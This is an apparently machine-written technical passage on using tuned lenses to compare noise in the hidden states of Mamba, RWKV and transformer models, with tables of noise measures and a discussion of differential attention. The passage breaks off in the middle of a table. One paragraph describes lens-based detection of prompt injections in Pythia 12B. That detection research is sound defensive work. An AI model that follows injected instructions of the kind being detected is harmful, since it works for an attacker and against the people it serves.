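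It is worth plotting these penalties for each model before comparing architectures. Low penalties around a layer mean that its reading doesn't depend on details specific to one translator. A sharp jump marks a change in the format of the hidden states. If one model has such a jump at a quarter of its depth and the other has none, a difference between their readings at that depth may come from that change in format.

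Belrose and colleagues also transferred a lens between models. They trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, using a sample of RedPajama, an open replica of LLaMA's training data, for both. They then applied the LLaMA lens's translators to Vicuna, with Vicuna's own unembedding. On a set of conversations with an assistant, they found no significant difference between the transferred lens and the one trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama, the transferred lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

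Belrose and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning changes little in the representations that the lens uses. But the worst case, 0.3 bits per byte, matters more when comparing noise. If a token averages four bytes, that is 1.2 bits per token, which could easily hide a difference between two architectures. So if the effect under study is small, even a fine-tuned copy of the same model should have its own lens.

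Two architectures trained from scratch need separate lenses because nothing aligns the coordinates of their hidden states. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the lower layers of one trained network were joined to the upper layers of another, and an affine map between them was enough to keep most of the performance. The difference in coordinates between separately trained models may therefore be roughly affine, in which case a separate affine translator for each model can correct for it.

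### Text unlike the training text

A lens can fit ordinary text well and still fail on the experiment's inputs. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses on image tokens with little success, which shows how large such a failure can be. In the models it studied, an image encoder and a small trained network turn each image patch into a vector that takes the place of a word embedding. GPT-5 judged whether any of a lens's top five words related to the patch.

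| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens, % interpretable | Tuned lens, % interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 |

For OLMo-7B with CLIP, the tuned lens scored higher than the logit lens in the early layers but 31 to 44 percentage points lower in layers 24 to 31. The average obscures this difference between layers. Weight decay, which pulls each tuned lens back towards the logit lens, didn't prevent the lower scores in the later layers.

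The score measures whether the words describe the image, not how well the lens fits the model, so a lens could match the model's output better and still score worse. The choice of target, the model's final distribution, probably made this likely. These models learned to predict the tokens of a caption, and their training never penalised their output at the image positions before it. Their final distribution at an image token is therefore a by-product of training, and a lens trained to match it won't necessarily produce words about the image. Other comparisons should read a lens only at positions where the model's own prediction is meaningful, such as the position just before the answer in a needle task.

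*LatentLens* also found that the vectors of image tokens are longer than those of text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. A bias fitted on text would hardly move a vector 100 times longer than the ones it was fitted to. The typical length of the hidden states is easy to compute, and a large difference between the lens's training text and the experiment's prompts is an early sign that the lens may not work well on those prompts.

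Researchers usually train the lens on general text and then apply it to a specialised task. *What do your logits know?* trained and evaluated lenses for three vision-language models on the Pile, then read them at the first word of the model's answer to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" The evaluation on the Pile can't show that the lenses also fit after an image, but a further check in the paper gives some evidence that they do. When stronger noise corrupted the images, the probability that the lens gave to "yes" fell towards the final layers, and the reading switched between "yes" and "no" more often from one layer to the next. These changes show that the readings respond to the input, but they don't establish how accurately the readings follow the model.

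Needle tasks have a similar problem, because their prompts are often long stretches of filler with one odd sentence in the middle, and the lens will have been trained on little text like that. Both the KL divergence and the bias-only comparison should therefore be repeated on the task's own prompts, only at the answer position, because an average over all positions would reflect almost entirely filler.

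### Mamba and RWKV beside a transformer

Paulo and colleagues were the first to compare tuned lenses across architectures, as part of a wider test of whether interpretability methods made for transformers also work on recurrent models. They trained lenses on Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and on a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4 model, and compared them with lenses on Pythia transformers. All the models and lenses were trained on the Pile, so differences in training text couldn't explain differences in the results. Because the models have different numbers of layers, Paulo and colleagues plotted perplexity against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

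At every layer, the tuned lens had a significantly lower perplexity than the logit lens, so the method works on all three architectures. But at the same relative depth, the Mamba lens had a higher perplexity than the lenses on the other architectures at every model size. Paulo and colleagues suspect that this is due to weight tying, because these Mamba models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and the other models don't. Without a control, someone might instead conclude that Mamba's hidden states are noisier than a transformer's.

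In a tied model, the hidden state for the current token x starts out as that token's own row of the unembedding, u_x. Leaving out the normalisation, the logit lens then gives token v the score

u_v · u_x

This score is usually highest for x itself, which is why Mamba's early readings return the current token. Another token can outscore x only if its vector is longer and points in a similar direction.

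The score also stays the same when v and x are swapped, so "York" after "New" scores the same as "New" after "York", although real text isn't symmetric in this way. The tuned lens can correct this because its score, u_v · (A_ℓ u_x), need not be symmetric, but A_ℓ has to move well away from the identity to do so. In an untied model, the embedding can already point towards the tokens that tend to come next.

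In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for the same number of steps on tied and untied versions of a single architecture, the transformer OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the KL divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 bits for the untied one. The gap persisted through the early layers, then gradually narrowed. The tied model's higher divergence may be surprising, since its embeddings are already in the format of the output.

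Lopardo and colleagues attribute the result to how the shared matrix learns. Early in training, the matrix receives a much stronger signal as an unembedding than as an embedding, so it mostly adapts to its output role. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.53 with its embedding. Strengthening the input-side signal during training reduced the imbalance. In their view, the first layers of a tied model have to work with embeddings that are better suited to output.

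The lens results alone don't prove this. The two OLMo models trained on different versions of their dataset. Training both lenses for the same number of steps may also have left the tied model's lens further from its best fit, because its matrix starts further from it. The constant baseline suggests this may have happened. Token frequencies in English have an entropy of very roughly 10 to 11 bits with vocabularies of this size, and the predictions of a model with a billion parameters average around 4 bits, so a constant reading would have a divergence of about 6 or 7 bits. By that estimate, the untied model's lens would be no better than a constant at the input layer, and the tied model's lens would be worse than a constant.

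Even so, the OLMo comparison supports the suspicion of Paulo and colleagues, at least for early layers. The support is weaker for later layers, where tying had less effect on OLMo but Mamba's lens still had the higher perplexity. Settling the question would take a Mamba model with separate matrices, trained on the same text and otherwise unchanged.

### What to match and what to report

The best comparison is between models of both architectures trained from scratch under the same conditions. When only existing models are available, they will differ in some properties besides architecture, and the report of the results should state these differences.

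| Property | What to match | What to report if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The corpus and the number of tokens | Lens fit on each model's own data and on a shared text |
| Tokenizer | The same vocabulary and splitting rules | Loss and KL divergence in bits per byte, and how many tokens the answer takes |
| Depth | The number of layers | Full curves against both layer number and relative depth |
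| Width | The length of the hidden state | Parameters per translator, and a check with low-rank translators of equal size |
| Normalisation | Its type and its place in the layer | Both, for each model |
| Embeddings | Both models tied or both untied | The probability that each layer's reading gives to the current token |
| Final loss | The loss on the same held-out text | Each model's final perplexity, and the lens's KL divergence as a share of the constant baseline |
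| Lens budget | Training text, tokens, steps, optimiser and number of seeds | Lens loss halfway through training and at the end |

Perplexity per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, at 1 bit per byte. If one model's tokens average four bytes and the other's average three, their losses are 4 and 3 bits per token, and their perplexities are 16 and 8. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this difference. It doesn't make needle probabilities comparable, because a city name may be one token in one vocabulary and three in another. The simplest solution is to use only answers that are a single token in both vocabularies.

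Depth is harder to match because a transformer layer contains both attention and a feed-forward network, while a Mamba block is a single unit. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, studied Mamba models with 64 blocks alongside Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers and the same width of 2,560. Layer 16 therefore means something different in each model. Relative depth, the layer index divided by the number of layers, pairs layer 16 of 64 with layer 8 of 32. *What do your logits know?* also reports lens quality by relative depth, for models with 33 to 41 layers, but divides each layer index by the highest index, so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. The choice of formula shifts the points noticeably in a shallow model, so a comparison should state which one it uses.

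Two models can be at different stages of the computation at the same relative depth. If one retrieves the needle at 50% of its depth and the other at 60%, a comparison at 55% shows a large gap in certainty even when their final predictions are equally certain. Curves across all layers reveal this difference in timing, which a single pair of layers would miss.

Width affects the lens because a wider model gets a larger translator, which makes the lens more flexible. Normalisation matters both because the lens reuses the model's final normalisation and because models differ in where each layer normalises. The update equation behind the lens assumes that a layer normalises its input and then adds its output to the residual stream. Some older models normalise after the addition instead, which changes the running sum at every layer. Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their results for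 this reason, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether iterative inference applies to such models.

Two models can sometimes be matched on final loss by using an earlier checkpoint of the stronger one, but they will then have had different amounts of training. The same number of lens training steps can also be enough for one architecture and too few for another, as the OLMo case suggests. If one lens's loss has levelled off by the end of training and the other's is still falling, the second lens should be trained until its loss levels off too before the two are compared.

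When models differ in many ways, contrasts within each model are safer to use than raw numbers across models. Wang and Reid rely mainly on such contrasts because their models differ in size, training, tokenizer and ability. With a tuned lens, the researcher can measure how far the reading moves from the bias-only readout within each model, then compare those distances across models.

Even after all this matching, Mamba differs from a transformer because it has a recurrent state that can carry information forward to later tokens. Wang and Reid built J-lenses for both Mamba's recurrent state and its residual stream, and tested how well each recovers a concept the model must work out on the way to an answer. A score of 1 means the lens always ranks the concept first. In Mamba-2, the recurrent-state lens scored 0.80 on order-of-operations problems and the residual-stream lens scored 0.46. On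 typo correction, they scored 0.71 and 0.30. The recurrent-state lens also beat a tuned lens on all six kinds of task. A low needle probability at one position in Mamba therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the fact, because the recurrent state may still carry it.

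## Choosing a measure of noise

A tuned lens gives a distribution over the whole vocabulary at every layer, so comparing architectures requires reducing each distribution to a number. Several obvious measures can change even when the noise doesn't. To show how, we use a long text that mentions that Mary is in the kitchen and that other people are in five other places, and ends with the question "Where is Mary?" The needle token is "kitchen", and the other five places are distractors. Below, z_v is the lens's score for token v before the softmax, and n is the needle.

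### Numbers read from a lens

The needle probability is

P(n) = exp(z_n) / Σ exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Schneider and colleagues use its average over test questions as their estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio. But the formula has no separate term for noise. The probability falls if the needle's score falls, if the distractors' scores rise, or if a token unrelated to the question, such as "the", gets a high score. It can also rise just because the lens has learned that "kitchen" is a common answer. And a single probability contains no information about how much the reading varies from one text to the next.

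The probability also depends on the overall size of the scores. Suppose "kitchen" has a score of 2, the five distractors have scores of 0, and the rest of the vocabulary is negligible. The needle probability is then e²/(e² + 5), or 0.60. If every score doubles, the probability rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 5), or 0.92. The ratio of signal to noise stays the same, because the lead of "kitchen" and any random variation in the scores have both doubled.

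Real models rescale their scores in a similar way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that write to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. These neurons lengthen the hidden state, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink. When *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the top three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium, output entropy fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by 0.1%. A lens reuses the final normalisation, so anything in those directions at an earlier layer would shrink the lens's scores too. One model could then have lower needle probabilities than another even if both ranked the tokens in the same order.

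The same change in a score can also have a large or small effect on the probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used such experiments to find where GPT-2 XL processes facts. The ratio showing how strongly the effect fell on the last token of the subject was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by the difference between two logits. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

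Taking the logarithm gives

log P(n) = z_n − log Σ exp(z_v)

On a log scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. The choice of scale matters most when averaging over questions. Suppose model A gives the needle a probability of 0.9 on 5 questions out of 100 and 0.001 on the other 95, while model B gives it 0.02 on all of them. The arithmetic mean is 0.046 for A and 0.02 for B, so A looks more than twice as good, although B does better on 95 of the 100 questions. The mean log-probability is −6.57 nats for A and −3.91 nats for B, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.0014 and 0.02.

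The mean log-probability has the opposite weakness, because one extremely low probability can lower it considerably. If B gave the needle a probability of 10^-30 on just one question, its typical probability would fall from 0.02 to about 0.01. The median and quartiles are safer than either mean, and a plot of the probabilities for all the questions is better still.

The log-odds of the needle against the set of distractors D is

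log-odds = z_n − log Σ_(d in D) exp(z_d)

This measure leaves out every token except those in the needle and the distractors, so a high score for "the" does not affect it. It most directly tests whether the reading favours the relevant fact over the irrelevant ones. Belrose and colleagues used a similar quantity to detect prompt injections, which are instructions inserted into a prompt by an attacker. At each layer of Pythia 12B, they recorded the log-probability of each possible answer, or the difference between the two log-probabilities if there were only two answers. A detector that flagged unusual curves in these values across layers was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler detector that used only the middle layer's hidden states did at least as well on eight of the nine.

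The guide to activation patching warns that such a difference can rise because the model gets better at the right answer or because it gets worse at the wrong ones. The log-odds also don't show how much probability the model assigns to the candidates. A needle at 0.9 with distractors totalling 0.09 has the same log-odds as a needle at 0.0001 with distractors totalling 0.00001. The log-odds still depend on the scale of the scores, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes often differs between models. The study reports both scores and probabilities. The share of questions on which the needle outranks every distractor doesn't depend on the scale, but it doesn't measure the size of the needle's lead.

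The KL divergence from the final output, D(p‖q_ℓ), doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is "kitchen", and one model's final output gives "kitchen" 0.9 and "garden" 0.1, while another's gives each word 0.5. If the tuned lens gives each word 0.5 at layer 6 in both models, the divergence is 0.53 bits in the first model and zero in the second. The second model looks less noisy at layer 6 only because its final output doesn't favor the correct answer.

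The entropy of a tuned-lens reading measures how widely the reading spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so it can be used on ordinary text. But a confident wrong reading has low entropy, and a reading can have high entropy because the text allows many continuations.

Prediction depth is the layer after which the top token no longer changes. Belrose and colleagues tested it as a measure of how difficult a question is. For eleven multiple-choice tasks, they compared the prediction depth in Pythia 12B with the point in the model's training after which its answer stayed fixed. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on every task, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of the eleven and negative on two. Prediction depth doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it measures only when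 the top token stops changing. A model that settles on a wrong answer at layer 3 has a low prediction depth, and a late switch between two tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 counts as much as a large change in the probabilities at the same layer.

The next table shows the effect of doubling every score in the example. The KL divergence values are based on an assumed final output from the model, with probabilities of 0.95 for "kitchen" and 0.01 for each distractor.

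| Measure | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Needle probability | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Log-probability, nats | −0.52 | −0.09 |
| Log-odds against the distractors, nats | 0.39 | 2.39 |
| KL divergence from the final output, bits | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, bits | 1.91 | 0.61 |
| Top token | kitchen | kitchen |

Someone who compared two models by any of the first five rows would conclude that the second was much less noisy.

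### Measuring signal and noise separately

A signal-to-noise ratio in the strict sense compares how far the hidden state moves when the answer changes with how much it varies when the answer stays the same. Measuring it takes many texts in which Mary is in the kitchen and many in which she is in the garden, with different filler in each. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean hidden states of the two groups at the position just before the answer, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within the groups. Then

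SNR = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

For a single number with standard deviation σ, this is (μ₁ − μ₀)²/σ². Its square root is the d′ of signal detection theory. If the two groups are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible classifier is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the score of "kitchen" minus the score of "garden" averages 2 in the first group and −2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The ratio is 4²/2² = 4, and a classifier that uses this difference is right 84% of the time. If every score doubles, the ratio is 8²/4² = 4, and the classifier's accuracy is still 84%.

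The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the ratio depend on the direction of the variation. If the two means are 2 apart along one axis, where the variance is 1, and the variance along a second axis is 100, the ratio is 4. Dividing by the total variance would give 0.04, even though the variation along the second axis doesn't blur the distinction. Such uneven variation is common in trained networks. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that training sharply reduced the variation along the directions that separate classes, even when the total variation within classes stayed large. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) also found that variation within classes was uneven in vision, audio and language models. The variation that mattered for classification lay along the directions of the correct class's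 centre and the centres of a few competing classes.

Σ also accounts for noise that two entries share. Suppose two entries each have a noise variance of 1, their noise has a correlation of 0.9, and the signal is a difference of 1 in the first entry only. The first entry alone gives a ratio of 1. Both together give 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, because a classifier can subtract most of the shared noise. Differential design relies on the same idea, but a hidden state's ratio includes the benefit of this subtraction whether or not the model performs it.

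That is both the strength and the weakness of the strict ratio. Any invertible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged, so two architectures can encode features in completely different ways and still be comparable, without a lens. But it measures what an ideal linear classifier could extract, and the model's later layers may extract less. A second ratio measures what the lens extracts. Leaving out the normalisation, the lens compares the two tokens along the direction w = A_ℓᵀ(u_kitchen − u_garden), and its ratio is

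SNR_w = [w · (μ₁ − μ₀)]² / (wᵀ Σ w)

SNR_w can never exceed the full ratio. If the full ratio is high and SNR_w is low, the fact is in the hidden state but the lens reads it poorly. If both are low, the hidden state either lacks the fact or varies too much for the fact to stand out. Irrelevant content that is the same in every text affects neither ratio, because adding a constant doesn't change the difference between the means or the covariance.

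Estimating the full ratio takes a lot of data. With hidden states of width 1,024 and 1,000 texts per group, chance differences between the two means would produce a ratio of about 2 even if the answer had no effect on the hidden state and Σ were known exactly. Estimating Σ from the same texts makes the problem worse. The solution is to find the best direction using half of the texts and compute the ratio along it using the other half. Repeating this with shuffled group labels should then give a value near zero.

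Other versions of the ratio describe classifiers that learn from only a few examples. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) defines the signal as the squared distance between two class centres, relative to the spread of one class. Errors fall if the signal grows, if less of the variation lies along the line between the centres, or if the variation spreads over more dimensions. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* uses a ratio with similar terms to study the brain. Because variation spread over many dimensions can help a classifier, such spread is a doubtful sign of noise.

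### Measures that need no lens

Much of the work comparing transformers with state-space models, the family of recurrent architectures that includes Mamba, nevertheless relies on measures of spread. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, compared the transformer Pythia 410M with Mamba 370M. They placed the hidden states of a prompt's tokens in the rows of a matrix Z and computed

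S(Z) = −Σ p_i log p_i, with p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. This prompt entropy is a property of the hidden states and has nothing to do with the entropy of a prediction. It is zero if all the tokens' vectors lie along one line, and log k if they spread evenly over k directions.

They also used InfoNCE, DiME and LiDAR to measure how stable a prompt's representation is under small changes such as random character swaps. InfoNCE is a loss that is low when two altered copies of the same prompt are easy to match. DiME is high when matching copies are much more alike than random pairs. LiDAR treats each prompt as a class, with 16 altered copies as its members, and compares the scatter between classes with the scatter within them. This is close in form to the strict signal-to-noise ratio. But because the classes are whole prompts, LiDAR counts every difference between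 two prompts as signal, including differences in irrelevant filler.

In Pythia, prompt entropy and LiDAR fell sharply in the middle layers, while in Mamba they stayed more even. Mamba also had lower InfoNCE and DiME values. By the paper's definitions, a lower InfoNCE loss means more stability and a lower DiME means less, so Mamba is more stable by the first measure and less stable by the second. If the InfoNCE values are instead a bound on mutual information, for which higher is better, Mamba is less stable by both.

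Skean and colleagues interpret the fall in entropy as compression that may discard irrelevant detail. They support this by reporting that Llama3-8B scored 63.85% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and that its middle-layer entropy had a correlation of −0.43 with performance. Mamba2-8B scored 26.76% and had no such correlation. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so Mamba2-8B showed almost no ability on the test that could correlate with entropy. Entropy also depends on the text. In Pythia 410M, replacing words with random tokens raised entropy, mostly in the early layers, and repeating a token lowered it in the middle layers.

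*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, added BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, Pythia's dipped in the middle layers, and Mamba's curves were flatter. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, all the measures were strongly associated with scores on 32 tasks that use hidden states as text embeddings, and DiME had the strongest association. This helps in choosing a layer within Pythia, but it doesn't show that a difference in DiME between Pythia and Mamba means the same thing as a difference between two layers of Pythia.

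The dip in entropy may also reflect little about most of the tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced it to the first token of the text, whose hidden state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several transformers. For example, 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another have an entropy of log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the first vector grows to a length of 1,000, the entropy falls to about 0.0015 nats, although the other 99 haven't changed. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented this growth in LLaMA3 8B by removing one component's contribution to the first token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M, the growth began at layer 5 whatever the input. The contrast with Mamba may therefore come largely from a single token,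 so a comparison should include a measurement without it.

Cosine similarity between tokens avoids this problem because it ignores length, but a component shared by all tokens can hide their differences. If every token's vector contains the same component of length 10 plus an individual component of length 1, at right angles to it and to the others, any two tokens have a similarity of 0.99, even though the individual components are intact and subtracting the mean would reveal them. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, first relied on this similarity. In most layers, the similarity was around 90% for GPT-Neo-2.7B and 70% for Pythia-2.8B, against about 30% and 10% for two Mamba models of similar size. They concluded that transformers make tokens alike early on, while state-space models keep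 them distinct for longer.

The latest version of the study covers 21 models and adds effective rank, the exponential of an entropy like the one above but computed from singular values. Dividing it by its maximum gives a value of at most 1. Hoang and colleagues measured effective rank on seven datasets and recorded what fraction of its peak value remained at the output. They also trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state to predict where in the prompt the answer was. In one task the answer was the value for one of 35 random keys, and in the other it was in one of 13 documents. Guessing would score 9.1% on the first task and 14.3% on the second.

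| Average over models | Transformers | State-space and other recurrent models | Hybrids with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 0.476 | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| Share of the peak left at the output | 87.3% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Token similarity at the output, as a share of its maximum | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.7% |
| Final-layer probe accuracy, keys | 78.3% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Final-layer probe accuracy, documents | 40.9% | 28.9% | 40.4% |

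By effective rank, the transformers now keep their tokens distinct up to the output. This reverses the overall impression of which architecture preserves more, but the two versions of the study don't contradict each other outright, since the early Mamba results also showed tokens growing more alike in the last layers. Individual models also differ widely from the averages. Two recurrent models, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, kept more than 92% of their peak rank, while Mamba-2.8B kept 30%. When Hoang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the recurrent models had the higher output rank on average, so the loss of rank in the trained models depends on what they learned.

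A third kind of measure follows a token's hidden state from layer to layer. The first version of the study computed how far each layer's state lay from the midpoint of its neighbours, averaged over entries. At 2,000 tokens, this distance was 0.19 for Mamba-2.8B, 0.28 for Pythia-2.8B and 1.93 for Mamba2-2.7B, so one Mamba model scored below the transformer and the other above it. These figures are in the units of the hidden state, so a model with vectors ten times longer would score ten times higher. The latest version uses a variation ratio and concludes that state-space models follow steadier paths across layers. But a steady path is weak evidence of low noise, because a hidden state that never held any information about the needle could be just as steady.

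### Which measure for which question

Which architecture looks less noisy depends on the measure. Mamba does better on early token similarity and the steadiness of the path, if distinct tokens and small changes are good. Transformers do better on output rank. On prompt entropy, Pythia does better if compression removes noise, and Mamba does better if compression removes information.

Probe accuracy is the closest measure to the needle question, and it is higher in transformers than in purely recurrent models. The probe results also show that spread is a poor guide to whether a model has the answer. On the key task, Mamba2-2.7B and a version of it with attention in 6 of its 64 blocks kept similar shares of their peak effective rank (10.0% and 11.7%), but probe accuracy at the final layer was 55.1% for the first and 90.8% for the second. Even within Mamba2-2.7B, the correlation across layers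 between effective rank and probe accuracy was −0.34 on the key task and 0.95 on the document task. The two measures can differ because a probe for 11 positions needs at most 10 directions in the hidden state, while effective rank describes the spread of all the tokens in all directions.

The measure should therefore follow from the question.

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
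| Does the reading favour the right fact over the others in the text? | Log-odds against the distractors | How often the needle outranks them all, and the needle probability |
| How early does the model settle on its answer? | Prediction depth, and KL divergence by layer | How often the final answer is correct |
| How confident is the reading? | Entropy of the lens's distribution | Accuracy at the same layer |
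| Does changing the filler disturb the stored fact? | The strict signal-to-noise ratio | The same ratio with shuffled labels |
| Is the fact present but hard for the lens to read? | The lens's own ratio, SNR_w, next to the full one | The lens's fit on the same prompts |
| Do the tokens of a text stay distinct? | Effective rank | The same value without the first token and after subtracting the mean |

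Schneider and colleagues hypothesize that irrelevant context disturbs the hidden states. Testing this calls for the strict ratio, measured on texts that have the same answer but different filler. The log-odds are an easier first check because they require only the lens's scores on the existing test questions and a list of the distractors in each text.

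## The published comparison of Mamba and Differential Mamba

The claim that irrelevant context makes hidden states noisy developed from measurements of attention weights in transformers. Schneider and colleagues applied the claim, and a remedy from the same work, to Mamba. They then used the tuned lens to check whether the remedy reduced noise.

### Differential attention

In *Differential Transformer*, Ye and colleagues compute two sets of attention weights for every position and subtract one from the other:

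DiffAttn(X) = [softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)] V

Each row of X is the hidden state of one token. Trained matrices turn X into two sets of queries (Q₁ and Q₂), two sets of keys (K₁ and K₂) and one set of values (V). Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of positions, and dividing by the square root of d, the length of a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Each softmax turns its scores into a map of attention weights. The model multiplies the second map by a learned number, λ, and subtracts the result from the first map. At the start of training, λ is near 0.2 in the first layer and near 0.8 in deep layers.

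Ye and colleagues compare this to noise-cancelling headphones and to differential amplifiers, circuits that output the difference between two signals and so cancel interference common to both. In the earlier example, one relevant token scores 5 points above each of 1,000 irrelevant ones and gets 13% of the attention. If the second map spreads its weight evenly over all 1,001 tokens and λ is 0.8, each irrelevant token's weight falls from 0.00087 to 0.00007, while the relevant token's weight barely changes, from 0.129 to 0.128. The relevant token then has 64% of the remaining weight.

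The wiring of a circuit can ensure that both inputs pick up the same interference, but nothing in the attention formula ensures that both maps contain the same noise. If the two maps were identical, the subtraction would shrink every weight by 80%, and the relevant token would still have 13% of the total. Cancellation therefore depends on training the maps to agree on irrelevant tokens and differ on relevant ones. *NDT* (2026), which proposes a rival design for sentiment analysis, questions whether cancellation explains the benefits at all. It hypothesises that attention components help by specialising in different aspects of the text, and that a model should combine them constructively. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) keeps the noise explanation but assigns fewer attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) to the subtracted map than to the other. Better retrieval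 would be consistent with either explanation, so it wouldn't show which is correct.

The subtraction also needs a normalisation step after it. In tests on models with 1.4 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues measured a validation loss of 3.087 for an ordinary transformer and 3.062 for the differential one. When they removed the normalisation of each head's output, the differential model's loss rose to 3.122, worse than the ordinary transformer's. Adding the same normalisation to an ordinary transformer made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues halved the number of heads in the differential model to match the ordinary transformer's parameter count and computation, but *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that differential attention still uses significantly more computation and peak memory in practice.

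To measure attention noise, Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a differential transformer, each with about 3 billion parameters, and gave them texts containing sentences that each assign a "magic number" to a city. They placed the sentence with the answer at five positions, from the start of the text to the end. The ordinary transformer's attention scores were 0.03 to 0.09 for the answer and 0.49 to 0.54 for the irrelevant context. The differential transformer's scores were 0.27 to 0.40 for the answer and 0.01 to 0.02 for the irrelevant context. With six such sentences in a text of 4,000 tokens and two cities to look up, accuracy was 55% for the ordinary transformer and 85% for the differential one. With only one such sentence, both models were right every time, so an ordinary transformer can retrieve a lone fact without subtraction.

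These measurements are of attention weights. The paper's only measurement of hidden states is of the size of their entries. Over 400,000 tokens, the largest entry was 3,609 in the ordinary transformer and 1,688 in the differential one, while the medians were 0.6 and 1.2 respectively. Very large entries distort a lens's readings through normalisation, as in Belrose and colleagues' work on the logit lens. A lens might therefore read a differential model more easily because its largest entries are smaller, whether or not the model attends less to irrelevant context.

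### Subtraction in a recurrent model

Mamba has no softmax maps, but it is still possible to calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a layer's output. At the centre of a Mamba block is a recurrent layer that Schneider and colleagues call S6. For a recurrent state that is a single number, it computes

s_t = f_t s_(t−1) + w_t x_t and y_t = r_t s_t

where f_t is the fraction of the old state it keeps, w_t is how strongly it writes the current input x_t, and r_t is how strongly it reads the state into the output y_t. All three depend on the input. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives the weight of an earlier input x_j in the output y_t:

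r_t × f_t × f_(t−1) × … × f_(j+1) × w_j

Schneider and colleagues treat these weights as an implicit form of attention, in which noise means weight on irrelevant tokens. The simplest way to copy differential attention is to run two S6 layers and subtract, S6₁(X) − λ S6₂(X), which they call Diff-S6. But S6 outputs have no fixed scale, unlike softmax weights, which always lie between 0 and 1. If one layer's outputs are around 1 and the other's around 20, subtracting 0.8 times the second leaves mostly the second with its sign reversed. They therefore add normalisation.

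They also move the subtraction outwards. A Mamba block surrounds S6 with a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, and a gate, which scales the output entry by entry. Earlier work had shown that the entire block also acts as implicit attention, with a richer set of weights. Diff-Mamba subtracts the outputs of two whole blocks, M₁ and M₂. Leaving out the normalisation of the block's input, its update to the residual stream is

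h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + (1 − λ_init) N[M₁(h_ℓ) − λ M₂(h_ℓ)]

where N is a normalisation and λ_init is a fixed starting value for λ. To avoid doubling the computing time, the implementation sends two copies of the input through one Mamba block, splits the output in half and subtracts. In the pseudocode, it normalises both before and after the subtraction. It also drops the block's usual doubling of its internal width, which keeps the size close to that of ordinary Mamba.

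In both versions, the subtraction changes only what the layer adds, not the irrelevant content already in h_ℓ.

Schneider and colleagues write that Diff-S6 "falls short of standard Mamba layers", and suspect that S6 alone is too simple to replace attention. Their results don't support the first claim. They compared the designs on Text8, Wikipedia text processed character by character, using six-layer models with about 128 million parameters. The table gives perplexity after ten passes through the data.

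| Design | Without the extra normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
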